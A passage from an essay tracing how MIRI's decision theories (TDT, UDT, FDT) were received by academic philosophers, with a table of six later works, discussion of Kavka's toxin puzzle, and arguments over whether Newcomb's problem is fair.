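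Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored their predecessors Gauthier and Justin Fisher. The bibliography lists three works by Gauthier but none by Fisher. Some academic specialists apparently overlooked Fisher's theory too, so its absence from the FDT paper is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares were careless with the literature.

Six works published between 2018 and 2024 give some idea of how authors outside MIRI have used its theories. They aren't a random sample, since most come from people who took part in the exchanges:

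| Work | Field | Use of MIRI's theories |
|---|---|---|
| Greene (2018) | philosophy | suggests FDT may solve a problem in Meacham's theory, but doesn't adopt it |
| Easwaran (2021) | philosophy | gives Yudkowsky's theory a place in a classification |
| MacAskill and colleagues (2021) | philosophy | extend the evidentialist's wager to FDT |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) | computer scientists in a philosophy journal | cite TDT and FDT while arguing against orthodox CDT |
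| MacDermott and colleagues (2023) | computer science | compare FDT with its rivals and think updateless EDT can replace it |
| Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) | philosophy | use FDT to show that one-boxing isn't peculiar to EDT |

All six treat FDT as one of the available positions, which is a modest kind of acceptance. None defends it as the correct theory, and none is mainly an attack on it. Five of the six have an author who had attended a MIRI workshop or, like Oesterheld and Treutlein, had worked on decision theory from a perspective close to LessWrong's. The ideas seem to have spread mostly through people who knew each other. The workshops may have caused this, though people already interested in the subject were also more likely to attend.

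### Similar ideas without contact

A philosopher may raise a question familiar from LessWrong without having got it there. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an essay by Andreou in the same Cambridge collection is about whether it can ever be rationally permissible to choose an option one knows to be the worst available. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which he set out on LessWrong a year later, this is never permissible.

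Andreou approached the question through older puzzles. In one, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. He pays in the morning, so by the afternoon drinking it can only hurt you. But if you can foresee that you won't drink it, it is hard to see how you could intend to. The problem resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the driver responds to a prediction rather than an intention. The essay's other sources are a puzzle by Warren Quinn from 1990 and one of Andreou's own from 2008. All three predate LessWrong.

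The same caution applies to any new academic theory that resembles FDT. Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Spohn each proposed ways to favour one-boxing without relying on ordinary EDT, and all four are in the Cambridge bibliography. A philosopher could have built on any of them without reading anything from MIRI. A citation, an acknowledgement or a dated draft would be better evidence of influence than the resemblance.

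### What the other side took from philosophers

Some ideas also went from philosophers to LessWrong. One commenter on the post about theists and undergraduates had been reading the academic literature and became more sympathetic to the complaint that Newcomb's problem is unfair. The commenter thought a full answer to the complaint would have to define fairness and show that the problem meets the definition.

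A reply in the same thread tried to do this by matching each theory to the class of problems in which it does best:

- CDT does best if the payoff depends only on the agent's physical act. This requires that nobody else runs a similar algorithm or can learn about hers except by watching what she does.
- TDT does best if the payoff depends on the kind of decision she makes in the situation she actually meets.
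- UDT also covers payoffs that depend on what she would have done in situations she never meets, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

This is more precise than the appeal to fairness in the FDT paper, but if each theory is best for its own class of problems, its supporters still have to show which class matters. A causal decision theorist can say that the first class is the one that tests rationality.

After 2018 the borrowing is easier to trace. Bensinger took up MacAskill's distinction between criteria of rightness and decision procedures, and Demski accepted MacAskill's complaint about fairness. By 2026 Schmied was comparing functional decision theory (FDT) with its academic predecessors, including the two that Schwarz had criticized the FDT paper for omitting.

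Bensinger and Demski used what they had learned to restate or repair their case, and neither gave up the view that an agent should reason as an algorithm. A survey that asked only whether to take one box or two would also have missed these changes, since each would have given the same answer before and after.
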